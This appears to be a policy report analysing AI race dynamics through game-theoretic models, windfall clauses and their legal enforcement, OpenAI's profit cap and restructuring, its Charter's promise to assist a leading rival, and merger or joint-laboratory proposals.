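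The gap that remains after a large donation is less worrying than the original one. A developer that has pledged 80 percent deploys at a value of 6.25 and expects to lose money, partly because it is giving most of the benefits away. If the recipients' gains count, the total benefit at that point covers the cost and both developers' expected losses, but it may not cover everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

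The result also changes if the developers care about the cause they fund. Suppose each of them values a donated dollar at *v* times a dollar of its own, no matter which of them donates it. The preemption threshold stays the same, because a developer gets this satisfaction whether it wins or loses. The survival threshold falls, because a winner loses less by giving money away. The gap closes when

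*w* = (1 − π)*D* / ((1 − π)*D* + *vI*).

If a donated dollar is worth 50 cents to each developer, the winner has to give away 80 percent to close the gap between the two thresholds, which are then both 6.25. Paying the rival 40 percent has the same outcome, because the loser values the winner's donation as much as a payment half its size. If the developers value donations as highly as their own profits, giving away 67 percent closes the gap, but both thresholds are then 3.75. If they don't care about the cause, no donation closes the gap.

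### When would firms sign a windfall clause?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It starts from a model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that no disaster occurs. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

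A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing. If *e* is 1, a firm considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can catch up by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Overtaking the leader would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can deter the laggard from overtaking only by keeping its own safety at or below Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

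A windfall clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, as long as the firms value the donations. Take the same race and let a donated dollar be worth 60 cents to every firm. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Pledged share (*w*) | Chance of disaster | Winner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

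The winner does best by pledging 71 percent, the smallest share that removes the danger, because pledging more only costs it money. It gives away most of its profits but no longer faces a 60 percent chance of getting nothing.

If the firms placed no value on the cause, the clause would have no effect on safety in this model. It would shrink the benefits of winning and losing in the same proportion, so a firm that was behind would be just as tempted to overtake. Both models suggest that the choice of cause matters as much as the size of the pledge. A company that wanted its pledge to slow a race should fund something its rivals also care about.

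Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would sign before they know who is ahead. In their main example, which has two firms and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent. Both firms gain by pledging all their windfall profits if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five firms the race is more dangerous, and the same formulas lower that threshold to 33 cents. Firms that value a donated dollar at 33 cents would then sign, even though a dollar kept by a rival is worth 50 cents to them.

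A firm might still prefer not to sign and to benefit from the safer race that the others' pledges create. Bova and colleagues prevent this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. One refusal would then block the clause for everyone, so the rule depends on knowing who all the serious competitors are.

### Would the winner keep its promise?

According to Bova and colleagues, firms that sign early will rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, because they would still prefer the clause to having none. This seems too optimistic. A leader whose advantage is at least *e* can afford full safety without any clause, so it would only lose by donating. In their two-firm example, the leader is that far ahead in about 56 percent of races. If the clause pledges all windfall profits and a donated dollar is worth 60 cents, the leader would prefer to have no clause in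 about 72 percent of them. (These percentages follow from the model's assumptions about how capability is distributed, but the paper does not report them.)

The problem is worse after the race, because once a firm has deployed a safe system and collected its profits, paying no longer reduces any risk. The firm is better off keeping the money unless it values the cause as highly as its own profits. The same is true of a payment to the rival. A promise to share the prize is therefore not self-enforcing in either model, and it slows a race only if the competitors believe that someone could make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

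### Making the first to deploy liable

Tan also considers a penalty *P* that only the first to deploy would pay, and only if its system proved unsafe. Because the rival doesn't share this cost, it does not cancel out. When the winner takes everything, the preemption threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / π.

Raising this to 6.25, the value at which deployment benefits the two developers together, requires a penalty of 2*D*, or 20. The penalty must be twice the damage to one developer because the developer ignores both its rival's expected loss and its own, which it faces in any case.

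Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a court could not collect after an existential one. A developer would therefore have to set the money aside in advance, either in escrow, where an independent custodian holds it, or through a catastrophe bond, where a legally separate entity holds the capital. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

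A deposit of this kind can be much smaller than 2*D*. That figure assumes the developer pays only if its system is unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance in the example. If the developer is certain to lose its deposit when it deploys without a certificate, it needs to put up only 2(1 − π)*D*, or 4. This is still four times the cost of deployment, but a smaller deposit also helps, since putting up 1 would double the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 2.5.

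All of these remedies need an outside enforcer, as Kapelko points out. A national regulator could demand deposits from companies under its jurisdiction, but not from their foreign rivals.

Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative in which a broker arranges for labs to share data and computing power, and spends its fees on safety research. Labs that went around the broker would lose access to future deals. The research would narrow Tan's gap by raising π, but if the loser gets 10 percent of the prize, the gap closes only when the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.25 percent. The shared resources would also speed up AI development, and Kapelko finds that the scheme fails if too much of the funded research improves capabilities as well as safety.

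### Developers that think they are safer

So far both developers have agreed on how dangerous deployment is, but Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The risk of catastrophe then no longer cancels out and instead pushes that developer to deploy earlier. Suppose it puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 20 percent and its rival's at 30 percent. By deploying first, it avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which offsets the whole cost of deployment, so its preemption threshold falls to zero.

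Sharing the prize can't slow a developer that is racing to prevent a more dangerous deployment by its rival. Even if the rival received half the prize, the developer would still rather deploy first. Tan adds that a limited AI disaster might make such a developer hurry even more, since it would take the danger posed by its rival more seriously. An independent assessment of both systems might help more if it convinced the developers that neither system was much safer than the other.

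### Verification near the end of a race

Inspection can help in Tan's model while both developers are far from AGI. A developer that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time doesn't need to rush to deploy first, so it can wait for the survival threshold. But a laggard that learns from inspection that the leader is about to deploy may release an unsafe system first. In the example with a prize worth 2, the laggard gets −1.4 by deploying and −2 by waiting. If the loser receives 40 percent of the prize, the laggard gets −2.04 by deploying and −1.36 by waiting, so it waits. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with prize sharing.

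### One deployment or a continuing race

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a higher hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. The results differ because Tan's developers face a single irreversible deployment, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed and responding to each other. A developer that holds back in Tan's model can't prevent the other's catastrophe or respond to it afterwards. Irreversibility alone doesn't explain the difference, since permanent stops make restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*.

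AI companies release new systems regularly and can adjust their pace between releases, so the model with a continuing choice seems closer to most of the race. Tan's model would better describe the final stage if one system could give its owner lasting dominance. Prize sharing would be most useful at that stage, because a threat to race again would no longer deter anyone. It would also be hardest to enforce then, because the winner might be too powerful for any court or government to compel.

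## What does a windfall clause bind a company to?

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an outside body that collects and spends the donated profits. What the company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A windfall occurs when one company's profits reach about 1 percent of that output. World output now exceeds $110 trillion a year, so the threshold would be more than $1.1 trillion. The brackets below are the paper's illustration of what a company might owe.

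| Profits as a share of world output | Payment on the profits within this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profits.

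These thresholds are high. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that reached 1 percent. The payments are also modest compared with those in the models of racing. A company earning 10 percent of world output would pay 18 percent of its profits, while the pledge that removed the danger in Bova and colleagues' example was 71 percent. With these brackets, the clause would do more to spread the benefits of AI than to slow a race.

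### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three organizations that could distribute the windfall. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary.

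If ten billion people shared the $488 billion equally, each would get about $49 a year. That would matter to the very poorest, but it would hardly replace the wages of someone who had lost a job to AI. A fund that chose its projects could do more for particular groups, but it would give its managers great power. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring several managers to approve each grant and giving an outside party a contractual right to sue the managers for misusing the money.

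### Why a company might sign

Signing costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060 on. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they get an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, a little over one and a half times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

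In return, the company might gain goodwill among customers, employees and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one, though sought-after AI researchers would probably not accept such a discount. They also expect governments to be less eager to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to share its gains. Any such benefits would begin when the company signed, even if it never had to pay.

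The expected cost of signing rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. If the company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same sums starting ten years after signing, the expected cost would be $170 billion by the same formula. A company that expects a windfall soon is therefore unlikely to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

### May directors promise the money away?

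Directors of a for-profit company must act in its interests, and shareholders might sue them for giving away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows companies to donate to charity, and under its business judgment rule the courts rarely second-guess what directors think will benefit the company. A donation must still be reasonable, and the courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide.

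Payments under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost when they signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for one year's work, but nobody could have counted on it in 2005. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to sue, because later payments under a valid contract do not count as new wrongs.

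This defence works only if a windfall is improbable when the company signs. Directors who had told investors to expect trillions in profits could not easily describe the clause as cheap, and would have to show that it brought the company very large benefits.

### Ways around the clause

Investors may prefer a competitor that has not signed, since it can pay them more if it wins. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company issue new shares that rank ahead of the distributor's claim on windfall profits. (Ranking ahead only in a bankruptcy would be worthless, because a bankrupt company has no windfall.)

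If new shares are exempt from the clause, however, the company can shrink its obligation by issuing them. If a company has 80 shares when it signs and later issues 10 more, the clause covers only 80/90 of its profits, and the top rate falls from 50 to 44 percent. A start-up could dilute the original shares to 1 percent of the total over many funding rounds and then buy them back. But if the clause covers new shares too, investors again have a reason to go elsewhere. Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, which would avoid this dilemma.

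A company might also try to move its profits where the distributor can't claim them. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all its subsidiaries. They add that a company can't lawfully pay its shareholders dividends out of money it owes the distributor. If a company sells its technology to one that hasn't signed the clause, the price counts as profit, and the distributor gets a share of that instead.

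The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the sale price is fair. Insiders may know long before anyone else that a research unit is close to a breakthrough. The main shareholders could have the company sell that unit cheaply to a second company in exchange for shares in the second company, which they would then receive as a dividend. They would still own the technology, but the clause would no longer apply to it. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth that day and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

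A future board might want to rewrite the clause. It could not do so alone, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce even a pure promise to donate. The 1 percent bracket makes enforcement easier, because a company that has made small payments for years can't credibly deny that it meant to be bound. But the company and the distributor can change the contract whenever both agree. A distributor that was short of money, or friendly with the company, might accept a smaller payment now in place of a larger one later.

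### The remedies problem

A court may be able to do little to help even a distributor determined to enforce the clause. If the company has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, the sum it owes is fairly easy to calculate. Earlier breaches, such as selling the technology before it makes money, are harder to remedy. English law illustrates the problem, and other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

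The usual remedy is damages, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other had kept its promise. If that depends on events that never happened, an English court estimates how likely they were, but awards nothing for chances it considers "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that a company with ordinary profits had been on its way to earning more than 1 percent of world output. The company would hold most of the evidence, and could quote its own directors, who justified signing by arguing that a windfall was very unlikely.

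The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. English courts do not grant this if the company received nothing in return for its promise. They also refuse it if damages would be an adequate remedy, and they may well decide that damages are adequate when the promise was to pay money. They will not make the company break a contract with a good-faith buyer either, so a sale to such a buyer can prevent the order.

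A company may save money by breaking a windfall clause. Suppose it expects to owe $488 billion, sees a 30 percent chance that a court would make it pay in full, and would spend $1 billion on lawyers. Breaking the contract would cost it about $147 billion on average. Paying would be cheaper only if breaking the contract also did more than about $341 billion of damage to the company's reputation.

Better drafting could improve the distributor's chances, but every fix has a weakness.

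| Change to the contract | How it would help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts, chosen in advance, sets the damages | A sceptical judge no longer makes the forecast | The company will want sceptics on the panel, and will know more than they do |
| Both sides declare that a windfall is not remote speculation | The company can't argue the opposite in court | A court may strike this out as a penalty |
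| The distributor gives something in return | Specific performance becomes possible | A court may still think money is enough |
| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | It may sway an undecided judge | Courts guard their freedom to refuse it |
| The company owes a unique class of shares instead of cash | Money can't replace shares that nobody else sells | The company may already have sold its best technology |
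| The company regularly discloses its research to the distributor | Breaches become easier to prove | Few companies would accept such monitoring |

Declaring that a windfall is a realistic prospect would also weaken the directors' defence that they had signed away very little. Shares look like the most promising fix, especially if the company hands them over when it signs, so the distributor doesn't have to sue for them later. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a related proposal for a Sovereign Automation Fund, which would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public. The fund would have to spend heavily long before any windfall, and boards could block it from acquiring a large stake.

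A tax on windfall profits would not need the company's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues support such taxes, but they expect each government to spend the money mostly on its own citizens, and they doubt a global tax is politically feasible. A company powerful enough to obstruct a lawsuit over the clause could probably obstruct a tax too.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a promise much like a windfall clause. It began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment. Any profits above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. OpenAI said it might change the arrangement as the world changed.

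According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post, the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. In a letter to employees, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one developer might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers (OpenAI, 2025). He added that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions.

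The worry that such a commitment would put off investors seems to have been justified. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that month that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance, although they did not single out the cap. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also held a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price, the more shares it can get.

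Critics questioned whether this exchange was fair. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the latest caps, which makes a full assessment impossible.

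The nonprofit gave up part of the gains from an extreme success in exchange for more money in ordinary outcomes. Let *K* be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. The nonprofit was entitled to everything above *K*, and now gets 26 percent of the total. If we ignore the warrant and the stake of about 2 percent that it reportedly held before, the old terms were better for it only if total returns exceeded 1.35*K*.

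Even so, 26 percent is more than O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets would yield unless the company earned over 13 percent of world output. (This ignores taxes and any new shares that dilute the Foundation's stake.) The Foundation also has wealth to spend before any windfall arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, first to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. It has started slowly, making about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

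The new terms also give the Foundation a reason to favour speed. One of its committees can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, but Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation will receive extra shares only if OpenAI grows very quickly.

OpenAI could easily renegotiate its promise because the promise was to its own parent. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The only independent parties with the power to object were the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there. They obtained 20 concessions, most of them about safety and control, and then allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. During the negotiations, the nonprofit's proposed stake rose from a reported $30 billion, between 9 and 19 percent of the company, to 26 percent. Outside enforcement may have made OpenAI concede more to abandon the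 promise, but it did not preserve it. An independent distributor with no stake in OpenAI's growth would have had less reason to agree to the change.

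## Would a company stop and help a rival that is ahead?

Besides capping its investors' profits, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions.

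A promise like this could make the leader more careful. In the race model that Bova and colleagues use, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the laggard allows, and that limit disappears if the laggard drops out. But people who are behind tend to do the opposite of what the promise requires. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind took more risks.

### Who decides whether the conditions hold?

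The Charter doesn't say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. The obvious standard is OpenAI's own mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but almost any competitor could claim to share it. In practice, OpenAI would have to decide how much it trusted the people running a rival company.

An outside evaluator could judge more easily whether a project is "safety-conscious", by examining its tests and security. The Charter doesn't call for one, so OpenAI would make this judgement too, probably by comparing the project with its own. By that standard, a developer that considers itself the most careful will never find a rival that qualifies.

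To judge whether a project "comes close", OpenAI would need to know what the rival had built but not yet released. The rival would be the best source, but it would have a reason to exaggerate if it wanted OpenAI out of the race. The two might also disagree about the goal, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but the Charter doesn't say who makes that forecast. The trigger also comes late. If a project's monthly chance of success stays constant until it succeeds, an even chance within two years means a 29 percent chance within one year and a 16 percent chance within six months. The two companies might spend much of that time negotiating. The commitment wouldn't apply if OpenAI believed it was level with the other project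 or ahead of it.

OpenAI's Charter leaves the remaining details to "case-by-case agreements", which need the rival's consent. It doesn't specify whether OpenAI must stop competing before it has an agreement. If OpenAI may wait, it can avoid stopping by asking for terms that the rival is sure to reject.

It is also unclear who within OpenAI would decide. A memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit requires the company's directors to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide safety and security issues. Leaving the race would be both a safety decision and the most expensive business decision the company had ever made. The Charter lists the promise under "Long-term safety", which suggests that shareholders' losses should not count, but the directors might disagree.

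The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove those directors, but the memorandum does not give its safety committee any explicit power to make the company help a competitor. The Foundation isn't very independent of the company either. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation announced that one of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also joined the safety committee.

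### What became of the promise

The promise had more legal weight before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Until then, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out while the restructuring was under negotiation. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, did not mention the Charter.

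The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on keeping OpenAI's Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. That memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it.

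These terms do more to protect the Charter as a document than to enforce its promise to stop and help a rival. A judge can easily tell whether the company has published its Charter, but not whether a rival is value-aligned and close to AGI. The rival is not a party to the memorandum and probably could not sue. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The memorandum requires the company to give notice before changing its mission, but not before changing the Charter.

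On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention stopping to assist a rival. In the nearest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That sounds more like a joint pause, after which OpenAI would return to its own project. Altman promised to be open about changes to the company's principles, but did not explain the omission.

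Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Publishing new principles does not repeal the old ones, and the Charter page still carried the promise on June 24, 2026. As of December 2026 the promise appears to remain formally in force, because the memorandum still obliges the company to publish the Charter. But a policy agenda that was still online in late November (OpenAI, 2026) names the five new principles as the guide to the company's work, so a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

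### When would both companies gain?

An example shows why a company might or might not keep such a promise. Suppose the prize for building AGI safely is worth 1, and a company gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. If the companies race, the laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. If they merge their projects, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent.

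In a race, the laggard expects 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the leader expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A merged project is worth 0.9, which the two companies can divide as they like.

| | Laggard gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Merger, no share for the laggard | 0 | 0.90 |
| Merger, 20% for the laggard | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Merger, 37% for the laggard | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Merger, 53% for the laggard | 0.48 | 0.42 |

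The laggard gains from merging if its share is above 20 percent, and the leader gains if the laggard's share is below 53 percent. A share of about 37 percent splits the benefit equally.

The Charter doesn't mention a share. Without one, a laggard that stopped and helped would give up 0.18 and get nothing in return. It would do this willingly only if a catastrophe were much worse for it than losing the race. If *D* is the extra loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, stopping is worthwhile when 0.3*D* exceeds 0.18, or when *D* is above 0.6, because stopping reduces the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points. A company that cares only about its own money can't lose more than it already has, so it would stop for free only if its existing business were worth more than 60 percent of the AGI prize. A company that also cared about other people's losses would stop much more readily.

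The range of shares that suit both companies spans a third of the prize. Its width depends on how much safer the merged project would be than a race, not on how far behind the laggard is. If the race had only a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the range would shrink to between 28 and 34 percent, and a small disagreement about the chances of winning could prevent a deal. For example, a laggard that put its own chance of winning at 40 percent would demand a share of at least 38 percent, which the leader would refuse. At the original risk of catastrophe, the same laggard would demand only 27 percent, well below the most the leader would give up. Companies that fear a race can therefore merge even if both are somewhat overconfident about winning.

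### Securing the laggard's share

The laggard loses its bargaining power when it stops, because that power comes from its ability to race. Suppose it has handed over its research and reassigned its staff, and now has only a 5 percent chance of winning a new race. It would then do better to accept any share above 3.3 percent than to race again. A leader that had promised 37 percent could offer 4 percent instead.

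The companies therefore need to fix the share before the laggard stops, and make sure the leader can't take it back. As with a windfall clause, shares transferred at signing are safer than a promise of later payments, although the laggard would also need protection against dilution. The companies could also merge in stages, with the laggard handing over more of its research as it receives more of its shares.

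The laggard could protect itself by keeping a team that can restart its project. But then the leader would still have a rival to fear and would be less free to slow down. The leader also worries that the laggard's researchers might learn the leader's methods and leave to found a new company.

The bargain is about safety as well as money. The merged project's 10 percent chance of catastrophe depends on the leader staying careful once its rival has gone. If there are no other rivals, caution does little more than delay the leader. If a third developer is close behind, the leader still has a reason to hurry. The laggard could ask for a veto over deployment, held by directors it appoints. A court could enforce that veto between two companies in the same country, but enforcing it between states would be much harder.

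### Sharing a laboratory from the start

Governments could avoid bargaining over a late merger by building AGI together from the start. Designs for a multinational laboratory differ mainly in what the members would share.

One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income, each has one vote in its council, and its convention requires it to publish its results and do no military work. They share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. They never shared commercial or military gains, and they did not give up their national programmes. Britain and France were developing nuclear weapons in CERN's early years. An AI laboratory on this model could do valuable safety research, but it would not slow a race, because every member could still develop AI at home.

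Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, is closer to a merger. Its members owned the satellites jointly, and their votes and revenue depended on how much they had invested. The American member, Comsat, began with a share of about 61 percent and managed the system. Members later agreed to consult the others before setting up a rival system that might do Intelsat serious economic harm. But the United States did not share its rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them commercially. That helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. An AI project that shared its revenue but not its core technology might create the same kind of rival.

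A stricter design would combine a joint laboratory with a ban on comparable work elsewhere in the member countries. This would remove the option of advancing alone, but only if all the main developers join and the members can detect secret projects.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model that would leave development to companies and let investors around the world buy shares in them. One commenter objected that this would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in the commenter's view had made the future more dangerous. The same objection applies to any merger that pays a trailing developer to stop. If developers expect a share of the winner's gains in return for giving up, more of them have a reason to enter the race.

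### Do fewer developers mean less danger?

A merger also changes the race for the firms still in it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

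A simpler calculation, made for this report, illustrates how having more rivals can raise the risk. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its own budget that it spends on safety. If *n* equal firms each try to maximize their chance of winning with a safe AGI, each spends a fraction (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its budget on speed. That is 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and these are also the chances of catastrophe. A firm with more rivals has a smaller share of the total, so extra spending on speed raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion. Merging three firms into two would lower the risk by about 7 percentage points.

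Danger also rises with the number of labs in Gan's model. But Polborn (2025), one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, describes a contest in which the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Merging the last two developers would then reduce the danger, while merging five into four would increase it. Economists therefore agree more about the benefit of ending competition than about the benefit of reducing it.

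Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a similar benefit. Competing firms may deploy too early even when they would choose the best time for society if they maximized their joint profit. They may also deploy too late, because firms sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

A government might get some of these benefits without a merger. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed could make private developers more cautious. They also find that rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to being more careful. OpenAI's promise might have had this effect if other developers had believed it.

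### A broker between competitors

Labs could also share particular resources while remaining separate companies. In Kapelko's scheme, a broker arranges these deals and spends its fees on safety research.

Suppose two labs are each worth 100 and a deal would raise their combined value by 10 percent, or 20. Finding what to exchange, writing contracts and checking compliance would cost them 24, so they don't make the deal themselves. In Kapelko's model, they will use a broker if its fee is lower than both the cost of arranging the deal directly (24) and the value of the deal (20).

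The fee should equal the harm that the deal causes by bringing deployment forward. Kapelko gives it as

*r* = *λ*e^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*,

where *λ* is the speed of safety research, *τ* the time spent on it before deployment, *D* the damage from a catastrophe, *k* the factor by which the deal raises the labs' value, and *μ* the rate at which that value grows anyway. Let *λ* be 0.1 per year, *τ* five years, *k* 1.1 and *μ* 50 percent a year. The deal then brings deployment forward by 0.4 years, and each year of safety research lost raises the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points. The deal therefore raises it by 2.4 points, and the fee is 2.4 percent of *D*.

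Whether the scheme works depends on whose damage *D* includes. If *D* is one lab's own loss of 100, the fee is 2.4 and each lab gains 8.8 from the deal. If *D* is a loss of 10,000 to the whole world, the fee is about 243, twelve times what the deal is worth, so the labs would refuse and the fund would receive nothing. Kapelko expects large labs to gain far more than any reasonable fee, but that is true only if the fee leaves out most of the harm.

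Once the broker has introduced two labs, they could make their next deal without it. The broker would exclude any lab it caught doing this. A lab stays honest if its half of the fee is less than the value of the future deals it would lose:

*r*/2 < *m*[(*k* − 1)*V* − *r*/2] × *γ*/(1 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of deals per period, *V* the average value of the two labs and *γ* the weight a lab gives to the next period compared with this one. With one deal per period and a fee of 2.4, a lab stays honest as long as *γ* is above 0.12. With a fee of 18, *γ* would have to exceed 0.9. The threat of exclusion therefore works well for a cheap broker, but poorly for an expensive one or near the end of a race, when few deals remain.

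The hardest problem is that research meant for safety may also make AI more capable. Let *ρ* measure how much the funded research does this, from 0 for pure safety work to 1 for pure capability work. The fund can make deployment safe in time only if *ρ* is below

*τ*Γ*α* / (*τ*Γ*α* + *Lκ*).

Here Γ measures how far the leading lab is from deployment, *L* measures how much safety progress is still needed, and *α* and *κ* measure how strongly the money speeds up safety and capability, respectively. If *τ*Γ*α* is 3 and *Lκ* is 1, the limit is 0.75. Once the leading lab has covered two thirds of that distance to deployment, *τ*Γ*α* is 1 and the limit falls to 0.5.

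Above the limit, no number of deals is enough. In a stricter version of the model, where safety accumulates over time, four times as many deals would halve the time the fund needs, but if the research also advances capability, they could cut the time until deployment by almost three quarters. Kapelko therefore wants the broker to measure how strongly each project's results correlate with general capability and fund only projects with a low score. Researchers still disagree about how to classify some kinds of work, such as studies of how models work internally.

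### What a merger costs

A merged project may be faster than either of its parts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. In the earlier example, if pooling computers and researchers raised the merged project's chance of catastrophe from 10 to 30 percent, the shares acceptable to both companies would narrow to between 26 and 40 percent. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 40 percent, the merger would no longer make anyone safer.

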